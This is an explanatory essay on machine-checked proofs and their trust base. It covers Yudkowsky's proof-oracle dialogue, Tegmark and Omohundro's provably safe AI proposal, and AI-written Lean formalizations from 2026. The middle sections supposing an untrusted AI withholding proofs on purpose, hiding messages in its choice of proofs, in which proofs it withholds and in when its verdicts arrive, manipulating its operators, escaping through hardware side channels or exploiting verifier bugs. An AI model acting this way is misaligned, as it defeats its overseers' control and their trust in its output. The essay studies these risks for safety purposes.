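# AI systems that output machine-checked proofs: unreadable proofs, bugs in theorem provers, and whether several checkers reduce the risk

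## What a machine-checked proof is and what has to be trusted

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in such detail that a computer program can verify every step. Mathematicians write such proofs in a proof assistant, also called a theorem prover, which is software with its own precise language for definitions, statements and proofs. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. It is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

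Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Hales now calls AI translation of papers into formal proofs a practical reality. An AI system can produce more formal text than anyone will read, and the reader may have no grounds for trusting the system that wrote it. The reader must then rely on the proof checker's result, so it matters what that result covers and what it depends on.

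### From a one-line theorem to a checked proof

One of the first theorems in the *Introduction* of Mathematics in Lean, a textbook, takes a single line:

`theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The theorem's name is `easy`. The formal statement, between the colon and `:=`, is the theorem in the prover's own language, together with the definitions it uses (here those of the natural numbers, addition and equality). The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works because both sides compute to the same thing. The natural numbers are built from 0 and a successor operation S, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Hence 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

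Lean's logic is a type theory, a system in which every expression has a type. The type of 2 + 2 is "natural number". The type of the equation 2 + 2 = 4 is "statement", and any expression whose type is this equation counts as a proof of it. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the type its author gave it, which compilers for ordinary programming languages routinely do.

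Few proofs are short enough to write directly as an expression. To show that if n is even, then m·n is even too, the textbook's version uses four instructions, which Lean users call tactics. They introduce m, n and a number k such that n = 2k; propose m·k as the number whose double should equal m·n; replace n by 2k; and call a procedure that finishes the algebra. The elaborator, the large part of the software that turns what a user writes into full formal detail, runs these instructions to build the proof itself, called a proof term, as a data object that a program can check again later. For this lemma, the proof term is a function that takes m, n, k and a proof that n = 2k, and returns m·k with a proof that m·n = 2·(m·k).

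The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in The Lean Language Reference, a parser reads the text, the elaborator expands abbreviations and translates everything into a much simpler core language, and the kernel must pass each new definition or theorem before Lean adds it to the known results. For a theorem, the kernel confirms that the name is new and that the statement is well formed. It then works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement, as *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, explains. If the two don't match, the kernel rejects the proof. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, gives the example of someone trying to prove that 3 is odd by offering k = 2 in the equation 3 = 2k + 1. Lean rejects this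 proof because it is wrong, even though the claim is true.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, part of a university course, expresses this narrow verdict as check((), p, A) = true. This means that the checker, starting from no assumptions, has validated the proof term p against A, the statement as it stood when the proof session began. The verdict doesn't depend on how a person or program found p.

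A theorem can pass the kernel and still rest on assumptions, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem and its lemmas use. Three axioms are standard. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one makes related elements equal in a quotient, and one is the axiom of choice. If the list includes `sorryAx`, part of the proof is missing. The word `sorry` closes any goal without a proof, and Lean records its use as this axiom. Users need the list because the editor's check marks beside a finished theorem cover only that theorem and appear even if one of its lemmas contains a `sorry`. Users can also add their own axioms. *The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's tutorial on overreacted, adds the axiom 2 = 3. The kernel will accept anything that follows from it, but the command will list the axiom for any theorem that uses it.

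### Why the checker can be small

Finding a proof may take years of thought or a vast computer search, but checking a proof term requires neither, because the term spells out each step and the rule behind it. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) describes a checker that uses no heuristics or search and only confirms that each step follows by a stated rule of the logic. The more complex software that finds proofs, including tactics, can stay outside this checker, which is called the kernel. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects it.

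Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, shows how much less effort it takes to check proofs than to write them. More than 700 people have contributed to it since 2017, and it holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, the official kernel rechecks the whole library in about 34 minutes of processor time. Nanoda, a small checker that shares no code with the official one, takes about 16 minutes.

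A complete checker can be small enough for one person to read in a few days. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, describes one they built for safety proofs about machine-language programs. The checker, the logic and the definition of safety total fewer than 2,700 lines of code. NQTHM, an older prover, did not separate search from checking in this way. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe NQTHM's results would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, since the program was longer.

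Checking a proof can still take a very long time. The kernel has to decide whether two expressions compute to the same value, and a poorly chosen proof can make that impossible in practice. Pollack's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could write out its value at 100. Checking a proof that computes this value to show that the value minus itself is 0 would effectively never finish, but it is easy to prove that n − n = 0 for every n and then apply that to the value. Lean's developers also acknowledge that someone can craft input on which their type checker never stops, but this does not make it accept a false theorem.

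### Is it a theorem?

Pollack splits the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer the first, which is only about whether the file contains a derivation in the given logic, but the reader then has to trust the machine.

The usual remedy is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A proof assistant meets it if a small independent program can check its proofs. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, in which the proof may take up several megabytes while the verifying program stays small, and a doubter can run a checker of their own choosing. The rival design, LCF, does not depend on stored proofs. In an LCF prover such as Isabelle, the prover's programming language has a special type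 for theorems, and only a few trusted functions can create a value of that type. An outsider who wants to recheck a result then needs the prover to write out the derivation, which is extra work.

People have seldom shared proof terms, even where they exist. Andrej Bauer pointed out on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) that nobody downloads Rocq's compiled files, which contain the proof certificates, and that everybody downloads the source files and recompiles them. This does little harm among colleagues but is riskier when the author is unknown, because Lean's tactics are programs that can do anything on the reader's computer while the proof builds.

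An export file avoids this because it is a plain data file of definitions and proof terms, which other checkers can read without running any of the author's code. The program that writes the file does not have to be trusted, because the checker examines the file's contents and then displays the statements it has checked. An independent checker is a program that checks the same proof terms as the official kernel but was written separately from it.

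Everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be valid makes up the trusted base. For an exported proof and one independent checker, *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the following:

- the logic itself, including any built-in shortcuts for numbers and text;
- the checker, which its developers must have written correctly;
- the compiler or interpreter that runs the checker;
- the libraries it uses for very large numbers and for text;
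- the operating system and the hardware.

Someone who skips the export adds the elaborator and the parser to this list.

Some of these items deserve more worry than others. On the logic, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore be a contradiction in a theory that set theorists have studied for decades. Pollack argues that a compiler or hardware fault is unlikely to turn a bad proof into an accepted one, and that it would be "incredible" for independent platforms to agree on the same wrong answer. Anyone can rerun a checker on another machine, but a mistake in the checker itself would still be there, so Pollack is most concerned with the checking program. He does not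 think formally verifying the whole stack would settle the matter in principle, because the verification would be another huge proof that needs a trusted checker.

The trusted base can also grow without the reader noticing. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is fast but adds the compiler to the trusted base. In versions up to 4.28.0, readers can identify such proofs by the entry `Lean.trustCompiler` in their list of axioms.

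Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a broader objection in 1979. They argued that an ordinary theorem gains credibility slowly, as people read, use and teach it, whereas people can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agrees with them about ordinary theorems but not about machine-checked proofs. He argues that different people can read different small checkers, run them all on the same proof and compare results, so confidence grows much as it does around a published paper. His reply works as long as someone actually reads the checkers.

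### What theorem is it?

No program can tell whether a formal statement means what a person intended, because the intention is not a formal object. The reader has to check this, but doing so is far less work than reading the proof. According to Pollack, the reader can skip the lemmas and read only the formal statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and any remaining assumptions.

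His running example is Fermat's Last Theorem. In *Mathematics in Lean* the statement fits on one line: for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2 and x·y·z is not 0, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Anyone with school algebra can compare that with the theorem they know. They must still check that "natural number", "+" and the power have their usual meanings in this particular file, which would be tedious to repeat for each theorem. Shared libraries help because many people have already read and used their definitions. A statement about objects from recent research may need a long chain of definitions, some of them new, that take real work to read.

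Lean's developers write in *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". They sort proofs into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and they put unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious class. This classification is a guide to how much checking to do and implies nothing about any given AI system's intentions.

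The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool named comparator for such proofs. A person first writes the statement in a trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where hostile code can do little damage, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof with a kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. According to the reference, the user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

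### What one proof of False would do

A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Even a bug in a rarely used part of the logic can undermine theorems on any subject, because it can allow a proof of False, a special statement that by definition has no proofs. If a checker accepts a proof of False, it has accepted a contradiction, and any statement can then be proved in three steps.

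1. Suppose the kernel has accepted a term p as a proof of False.
2. To argue by cases from a statement, one gives an argument for each way in which that statement could have come about. False has no such ways, so there are no cases to handle. For any statement Q whatever, the logic therefore contains a function that turns a proof of False into a proof of Q.
3. Apply this function to p. The result has type Q, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of Q.

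Q could be 2 = 3, a famous conjecture, or that conjecture's negation. The function in step 2 can't be removed, because it is a legitimate part of the logic that mathematicians use constantly to dismiss cases that cannot occur. The final theorem's statement can be exactly the one the reader asked for, and its list of axioms can contain nothing unexpected, even when the contradiction is in a lemma thousands of lines earlier.

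### Four ways an accepted proof can mislead

A reader who holds an accepted proof can still be wrong about what they have, in four ways:

1. The statement is not what the reader thinks. The proof is valid, but a definition somewhere underneath differs from the usual one, or a symbol on the screen only resembles the familiar one.
2. Nobody understands the proof. The theorem may be true and be exactly the one intended, yet no person can explain why it holds, and no human reading stands behind the program's verdict.
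3. The kernel has a bug. It checks the right proof term against the right statement and accepts a step that the logic does not allow.
4. Software around the kernel is deceived. The kernel may work perfectly, but a fault or a trick in the surrounding programs means that it never received the proof in question, or that the user sees a different result from the one it checked.

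## The proposal for an AI that outputs only checked proofs

A kernel checks a proof in the same way no matter who or what found it, so a checked proof looks safe to accept from an AI that nobody trusts. A proof oracle is an AI system whose only permitted output is a proof, which a program then checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at such a system through a dialogue between Alice, who keeps adding restrictions to an AI, and Bob, who looks for ways around them. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. The dialogue is undated but probably comes from around 2015 or 2016, since Yudkowsky created *Arithmetical hierarchy* (2016), a page on the same website, Arbital, in January 2016. The second half is an outline in short notes labelled "Work in progress", so the reader has to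 fill in some of the reasoning.

### Alice's restrictions and Bob's objections

Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, usually called an oracle. Bob objects that it is safe only to the extent that its builders can give it the right goal, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define formally. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* summarizes a related argument by Yudkowsky that every oracle will be somewhat like an agent with goals of its own. Few possible beliefs are correct, so a system that reaches correct ones must have some method of selecting them.

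Bob also asks how much less useful the restriction makes the AI. He compares the oracle with a "genie", an AI that acts in the world and might, for example, build its own nanotechnology. A genie could stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a time, and Bob calls an achievement on that scale pivotal. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer than a genie, he would not give up the genie's usefulness for it. An oracle that writes the code for a genie is just as useful as a genie but no easier to build safely.

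Alice responds by isolating the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the flow of electrons in the computer's transistors, and that people cannot list every strategy something much smarter than them might find. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware, so it cannot work out how its computations affect the radio signal.

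Bob then objects that the AI could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice says she won't tell it that humans exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that when an answer arrives also carries information, and Alice replies that they will time it, presumably meaning that the operators will set the release time.

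The AI's output is now so limited that Bob asks what anyone could do with it. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies is better for getting the world through the dangers of AI. The answer takes one bit, but nobody can check it. Alice argues that this AI cannot coordinate with future AIs. Bob says that it can and that there is proof of this, probably referring to MIRI's results on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. An AI with the wrong goals could therefore recommend whichever policy makes a hostile AI more likely later.

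Alice's last design makes the answer checkable. People choose the theorems in advance, and the AI writes proofs of them in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and passes them to a verifier. The verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys it. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work".

His notes don't explain the concession, but the difference from the policy question is fairly clear. A dishonest AI could recommend either policy, but if the verifier works, it cannot produce a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can only withhold a proof it has. Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry on the Arbital page from 2016. One example can confirm a statement of the form "there exists an x such that ...", but no finite search of an infinite range can refute it. "A proof of this theorem exists"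 has that form. A 1 therefore establishes that the theorem is provable, while a 0 could mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it withheld one.

The thermite destroys the verifier after it has read a long file from an untrusted source. The verifier's memory still holds the proof, and the file may have altered its software. Destroying the machine prevents anyone from looking at the proof later or reusing the machine for the next question.

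### How much information a proof carries

Bob's concession depends on people seeing the verdict but never the proof, because the AI's choice of proof can carry a message. If the verifier would accept any of 2^k different proofs of a theorem, anyone who reads the AI's proof learns which one it picked, which is k bits of information. The theorem is true whichever proof the AI picks, so checking the proof does not limit what the AI can communicate this way.

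It is easy to produce different proofs of the same theorem. If a proof uses 20 lemmas that don't depend on each other, it can list them in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, so the choice of order carries 61 bits. A proof with 1,000 places where two forms are equally valid, such as applying a + b = b + a before or after some unrelated step, has 2^1000 versions. Choosing among them carries 1,000 bits, or 125 characters at 8 bits each, which is enough for a sentence or two. In a proof as long as that of the Kepler conjecture, which has 500,000 lines, one such choice per line could encode 62,500 characters, about 10,000 words of English.

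A program could remove some of this freedom by renaming variables and sorting lemmas into a standard order before anyone sees the proof. It could not remove the choice between substantially different arguments unless people already knew which argument to expect. But k is only an upper limit, and a hidden message does harm only if a reader can decode it or is swayed by it without noticing. The readers may include other AI systems that train on published proofs, which is where Bob's worry about coordination applies.

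A verdict alone carries at most one bit per question. If people submit 20 theorems, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns of verdicts. The AI can choose among fewer patterns, because it cannot get a verdict of "proved" without a valid proof. If it can prove 12 of the 20, it can withhold the proofs of any of those 12, which gives it 2^12 = 4,096 patterns to choose from, or 12 bits.

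The timing of the verdicts can raise this limit. If the operators wait up to an hour for each verdict and record its arrival to the nearest second, each of the two possible verdicts can arrive at 3,600 different times. That makes 7,200 outcomes, or nearly 13 bits per question. If the operators instead release every verdict at the end of the hour, the limit is one bit again.

### What the verifier and the statement have to get right

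No person sees the proof, but all of it reaches the verifier, so the design needs a verifier without exploitable bugs. A soundness bug would let the AI obtain a 1 for a false theorem. In the example with 20 theorems, the AI could then set all 20 verdicts instead of 12, and people would have no reason to doubt any of them. This worry is realistic because a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, has passed two Lean checkers. A security flaw could be worse, because a specially built file might take control of the verifier's machine and make it output something other than a single bit, and the thermite would come too late to prevent that.

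The formal statement also has to mean what the people who write it intend. They write it in advance, so the AI cannot tamper with the wording, but they can still make a mistake in a definition. The AI might then give a valid proof of the faulty statement, and the resulting 1 would mislead everyone.

Hiding the proof makes both kinds of error harder to catch. A three-line proof of a famous conjecture will make a mathematician suspect the statement or the checker, but a 1 alone gives no such clue. It is also impossible to run the proof through a different checker after the verifier has burned. The operators could send copies to several verifiers beforehand and release a 1 only if all of them accept. This would still reveal only one bit, and it would help against any bug that the verifiers don't share.

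### The dispute over usefulness

Bob has agreed that the system might be safe, but he calls it useless. Alice proposes asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable in ZF. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice answers that the system could advance mathematics in general, and Bob says she is "contributing one more thingy to a big pool". He means that people who like a project tend to present its modest contribution as a decisive one. Alice calls this unfair, because the system could take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years.

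Bob bases his reply on MIRI's own research. He says its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. When they do, they can usually settle it and move on, and they have never been stuck on a known statement for more than perhaps a week. If they had had Alice's box from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be only a week or a month ahead. They spend most of their effort thinking up theorems, and the box doesn't help with that.

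Calling the box "useless" is justified only if nothing matters except preventing an AI catastrophe, and Bob himself grants that it would move whole fields decades ahead. He is more convincing when he argues that a box that answers exact questions is of little help to people who don't yet know what to ask. But many people do have exact questions. A comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* page points out that the box is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Engineers can write many design and scheduling problems in this form, so the box would have uses well outside pure mathematics.

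The comments on Arbital also describe a way to get the solution out of yes-or-no answers. The questioner asks whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and continues digit by digit. A solution of 100 digits takes at most 200 questions. The comment adds that an AI that sometimes declines to answer could still cause trouble. If the formula has 2^30 solutions, an AI that declines at the right moments can steer the questioner to any one of them, and by the counting argument that choice carries 30 bits. If there is only one solution, the AI can reveal or withhold it but cannot substitute another. The method is therefore safest for questions with a single right answer and riskiest for open-ended design, where many answers would pass.

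Alice tries once more to answer Bob's objection. If the hard part is thinking up theorems, the AI could suggest them. For instance, it might show MIRI the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that can build successors it has good reason to trust. Bob is now "very worried". A proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from certain definitions, and here the AI would choose the definitions. It could offer a framework for future AI and a true theorem about it, while the framework had a flaw that the theorem didn't cover. Bob names several traps in decision theory that could be the flaw, including "Pascal's Mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions, blackmail, and "probable environment hacking", in which an outside intelligence influences an agent by controlling the surroundings the agent thinks it is most likely to be in.

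The number of bits understates this danger, because people would build what the chosen theorem describes, so the AI would directly influence the design of its successors. Choosing one theorem from a million conveys only about 20 bits, much less than the choice of a long proof.

Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that people overestimate how much easier a restricted AI is to build, and that the concrete uses they name for one often turn out to be unsafe or not very useful. The dialogue supports this well where the goal is a theory of AI design, but much less well for ordinary mathematics, which has long lists of exact statements written before any AI existed. However, mathematicians also want to learn from proofs, and the AI-written proofs published in 2026 lack Alice's main protection because anyone can read them.

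### Proofs about code and machines

A later proposal would use untrusted proofs to control AI in the world at large. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level in every area, only if it provably meets requirements that humans specify. Like Alice, they start from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that proofs are easy to check. One verifier for the proof system Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. In their plan, AI may write both the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

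The central component is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis in which a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a given specification. Someone has to find a suitable algorithm, write the specification, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to humans, with help from AI. They expected AI to take over the proving soon, citing an OpenAI system that had proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and a Meta system that had proved 82.6% in 2022.

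Under the proposal, most deployed programs would probably be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. AI tools would produce this code by extracting what a network had learned. A global standard would then require powerful hardware to run only code that proves its own compliance. "Provable contracts", formal rules that secure hardware enforces, would govern physical actions too. One example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design, manufacture and spread a virus. The design software, the data center's chips, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each not operate without a proof of safety.

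To argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough, they use Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find. This is reasonable for a finite machine with an exact description, because one could in principle examine every state. For a real device, the reasoning applies only to the description of it. If the description is incomplete, that may be why a proof is missing, and the device may have a weakness even when a proof exists.

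An accepted false proof would do more damage here than in Alice's design, where it gives people a wrong belief about a theorem and causes harm only if someone acts on that belief. In Tegmark and Omohundro's system, acceptance itself triggers the action, such as synthesizing DNA or launching a drone. The checker also runs all the time, on proofs that adversaries may have written, and nobody destroys it afterwards. The AI has far more freedom too. If 2^k programs meet the specification, it may supply any of them, including one that does something harmful that the specification fails to rule out.

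Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AGI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That is true of a consistent logic, but it is an assumption about the software and hardware that check the proofs. They recognize the problem for hardware. They treat the proof-checking hardware as the core of the system's security, list tamper detection among the unsolved problems, and mention an attack in which a component hidden in a chip during manufacture later opens a back door.

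### Replies to the proposal, and its position in 2026

Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), an early response, called the plan a plausible strategy. Most of the later criticism concerns the step from mathematics to the physical world. Tegmark's 2023 talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, had set a very high standard, that harm should be impossible according to the laws of physics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a related framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. He argues that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world and that the verification is sound.

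The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives examples to support the doubt about world models. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not other failures such as a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of it.

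Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be much harder. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even a good model would need starting data that nobody has. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The essay also raises the problem of how the owner of a DNA synthesizer could know that the machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no back door. Proofs about an online chatbot have the same weakness, since the user cannot see which system is answering.

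One commenter on the essay considers this unfair to the proposal, and argues that nobody needs to simulate a human body to show that a synthesizer cannot make any of a fixed list of pathogens, or that nobody can enter a computer without the right password. Omohundro gives a similar defense in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He says that his aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, and that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start. No method can verify every possible program, but he argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs. He adds that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena. Another commenter replies that these laws don't provide usable models, because nobody can use them to predict in detail how water freezes without experiments to guide the approximations.

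According to a further comment, a programmer can, with enough work, prove that a program behaves as specified whatever input it receives, which also protects it against many attacks. But the programmer can't prove that the program will never harm something else, for instance by sending a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database server, because the specification would have to cover every way in which the rest of the world can break. Omohundro also accepts that an AI might avoid the protected infrastructure by building its own in a hidden place. His long-term solution requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he regards the period before that as the most dangerous.

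In the same discussion, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach PhD level at theorem proving by 2026, and he thought this would make many safety applications possible. That forecast has come true, and AI systems now solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. This removes much of the difficulty that Tegmark and Omohundro saw in producing proofs about code. It does less to answer the essay, which already accepted that AI would help with proving and argued that the main difficulty was in models, measurements and specifications. The proposal is therefore strongest for software, because a program is already a formal object and needs no model of biology or human behavior. Even for software, a proof protects people only if the specification covers what they need and the checker rejects every false proof.

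## Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups: proofs and statements too long to read

In September and October 2026, two companies released Lean proofs of theorems that mathematicians had accepted for decades. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, and Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups has 43.1 million. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read the first proof and more than four years to read the second.

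Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement that anyone can compare with the original, but no person can follow the whole formal proof. The classification of the finite simple groups has the same problem, and its statement also depends on thousands of lines of definitions, so a reader who trusts the software completely may still not know which theorem it has checked.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

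Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize a modern version of the proof in Lean. People expected the work to take years.

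Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published on September 4, 2026, describes how the company's AI model Claude formalized a proof of the theorem in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher with a group at Columbia University, gave occasional high-level instructions to dozens of Claude agents working in parallel. In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group that keeps every theorem statement in a graph showing which results depend on which. An agent can pick an open statement and prove it while others work elsewhere in the graph. The finished proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib. *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's first reaction on his blog Xena, identifies the argument as Wiles's, as presented in a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so the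 agents were translating a known proof.

According to a companion paper, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team of people started the run, commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The agents wrote the 29,511 theorems that the proof uses, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A human reviewer noticed that at one point the proof follows a different argument by Barry Mazur from the one people usually cite. Claude confirmed this by reading through the statements of the finished proof. An expert can therefore still follow the outline of such a proof, even though the details are too long to read.

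Buzzard describes his own check in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Anthropic asked him to look at the code, so he downloaded it and put it in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. He tried to compile it, which means running the source files through Lean, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

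The first outside check of the proof thus depended on hardware that its author supplied. A proof can be so large that an ordinary reader lacks the hardware to check it even mechanically, though this is no reason to doubt the result. Anthropic also ran the independent checker nanoda, and used the comparator to confirm that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. A reader who accepts Mathlib's one-line statement therefore has to trust the software, but has little reason to worry about what the theorem says.

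### What mathematicians lose when they cannot read a proof

Formalizing a theorem that nobody seriously doubted adds little to anyone's confidence in it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that the value of such a proof must come from what people can do with it, such as generalizing results, finding connections between fields and improving the underlying concepts. By that standard they think the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value", and Buzzard is continuing his own project. In September he had told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs were now robust enough to build on. The two judgments are compatible. The agents did build thousands of theorems on top of one another, but people may still learn nothing from reading the code.

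Reading a proof is also a check on the software. A kernel with a soundness bug could accept a step that makes no sense. A referee following the argument can object to such a step, but if nobody reads the proof, nobody will catch it. If a bug in Lean discredited a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians would still have good reason to accept the theorem, because experts have studied Wiles's proof for three decades.

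New theorems lack that protection. In September 2026 OpenAI announced solutions that blow up in finite time for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Avigad and colleagues, there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct. That confidence comes from the Lean version of the proof, as they describe the version in ordinary language as "mostly incomprehensible".

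Human readers miss errors even in published proofs. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that translating the proof into Lean exposed many small errors and 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof takes a different route. But readers and kernels tend to make different kinds of mistakes. People skip routine steps and miss dropped conditions that a kernel will catch, while a faulty kernel may accept an absurd step that any specialist would question. A human reader is therefore more useful as a second check than the human error rate alone would suggest.

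### The dispute over unsurveyable proofs

Philosophers began to argue about proofs of this kind after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976. By this theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer work through them.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can check it from beginning to end, but no mathematician could survey the computer's part of this one. People accepted it because they believed the program was right and the machine had run it correctly, which are empirical beliefs about a physical object. Tymoczko concluded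 that anyone who accepts the theorem has let something like an experiment into mathematics.

He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius named Simon. In time they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, even when nobody else can follow the reasoning. Human mathematicians who justify a step with "by computer" likewise depend on the reliability of a source. The comparison fits a proof made of thousands of cooperating AI steps even better than it fitted Appel and Haken's program, but Simon offers only his word, while an AI system that writes in Lean has to supply a proof term that other people's software can check.

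Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being known to be one. People need to survey a proof to verify it, but an argument can be valid even if no one can read it. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in the same year that traditional proofs already depend on empirical beliefs. Someone who does a long calculation by hand trusts their memory, their notes and their arithmetic.

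Teller's answer works well for formal proofs, because whether a proof term obeys the rules of Lean's logic doesn't depend on anyone having the patience to read it. It leaves open Tymoczko's question about what a person knows after reading only the verdict. That person's grounds for believing the theorem are facts about software, which can be strong or weak grounds. A small kernel that many people have read and used on many proofs provides better grounds than a large program written for one theorem. Formalization has also provided these better grounds for the four-color theorem, which is on Hales's list of formalized results.

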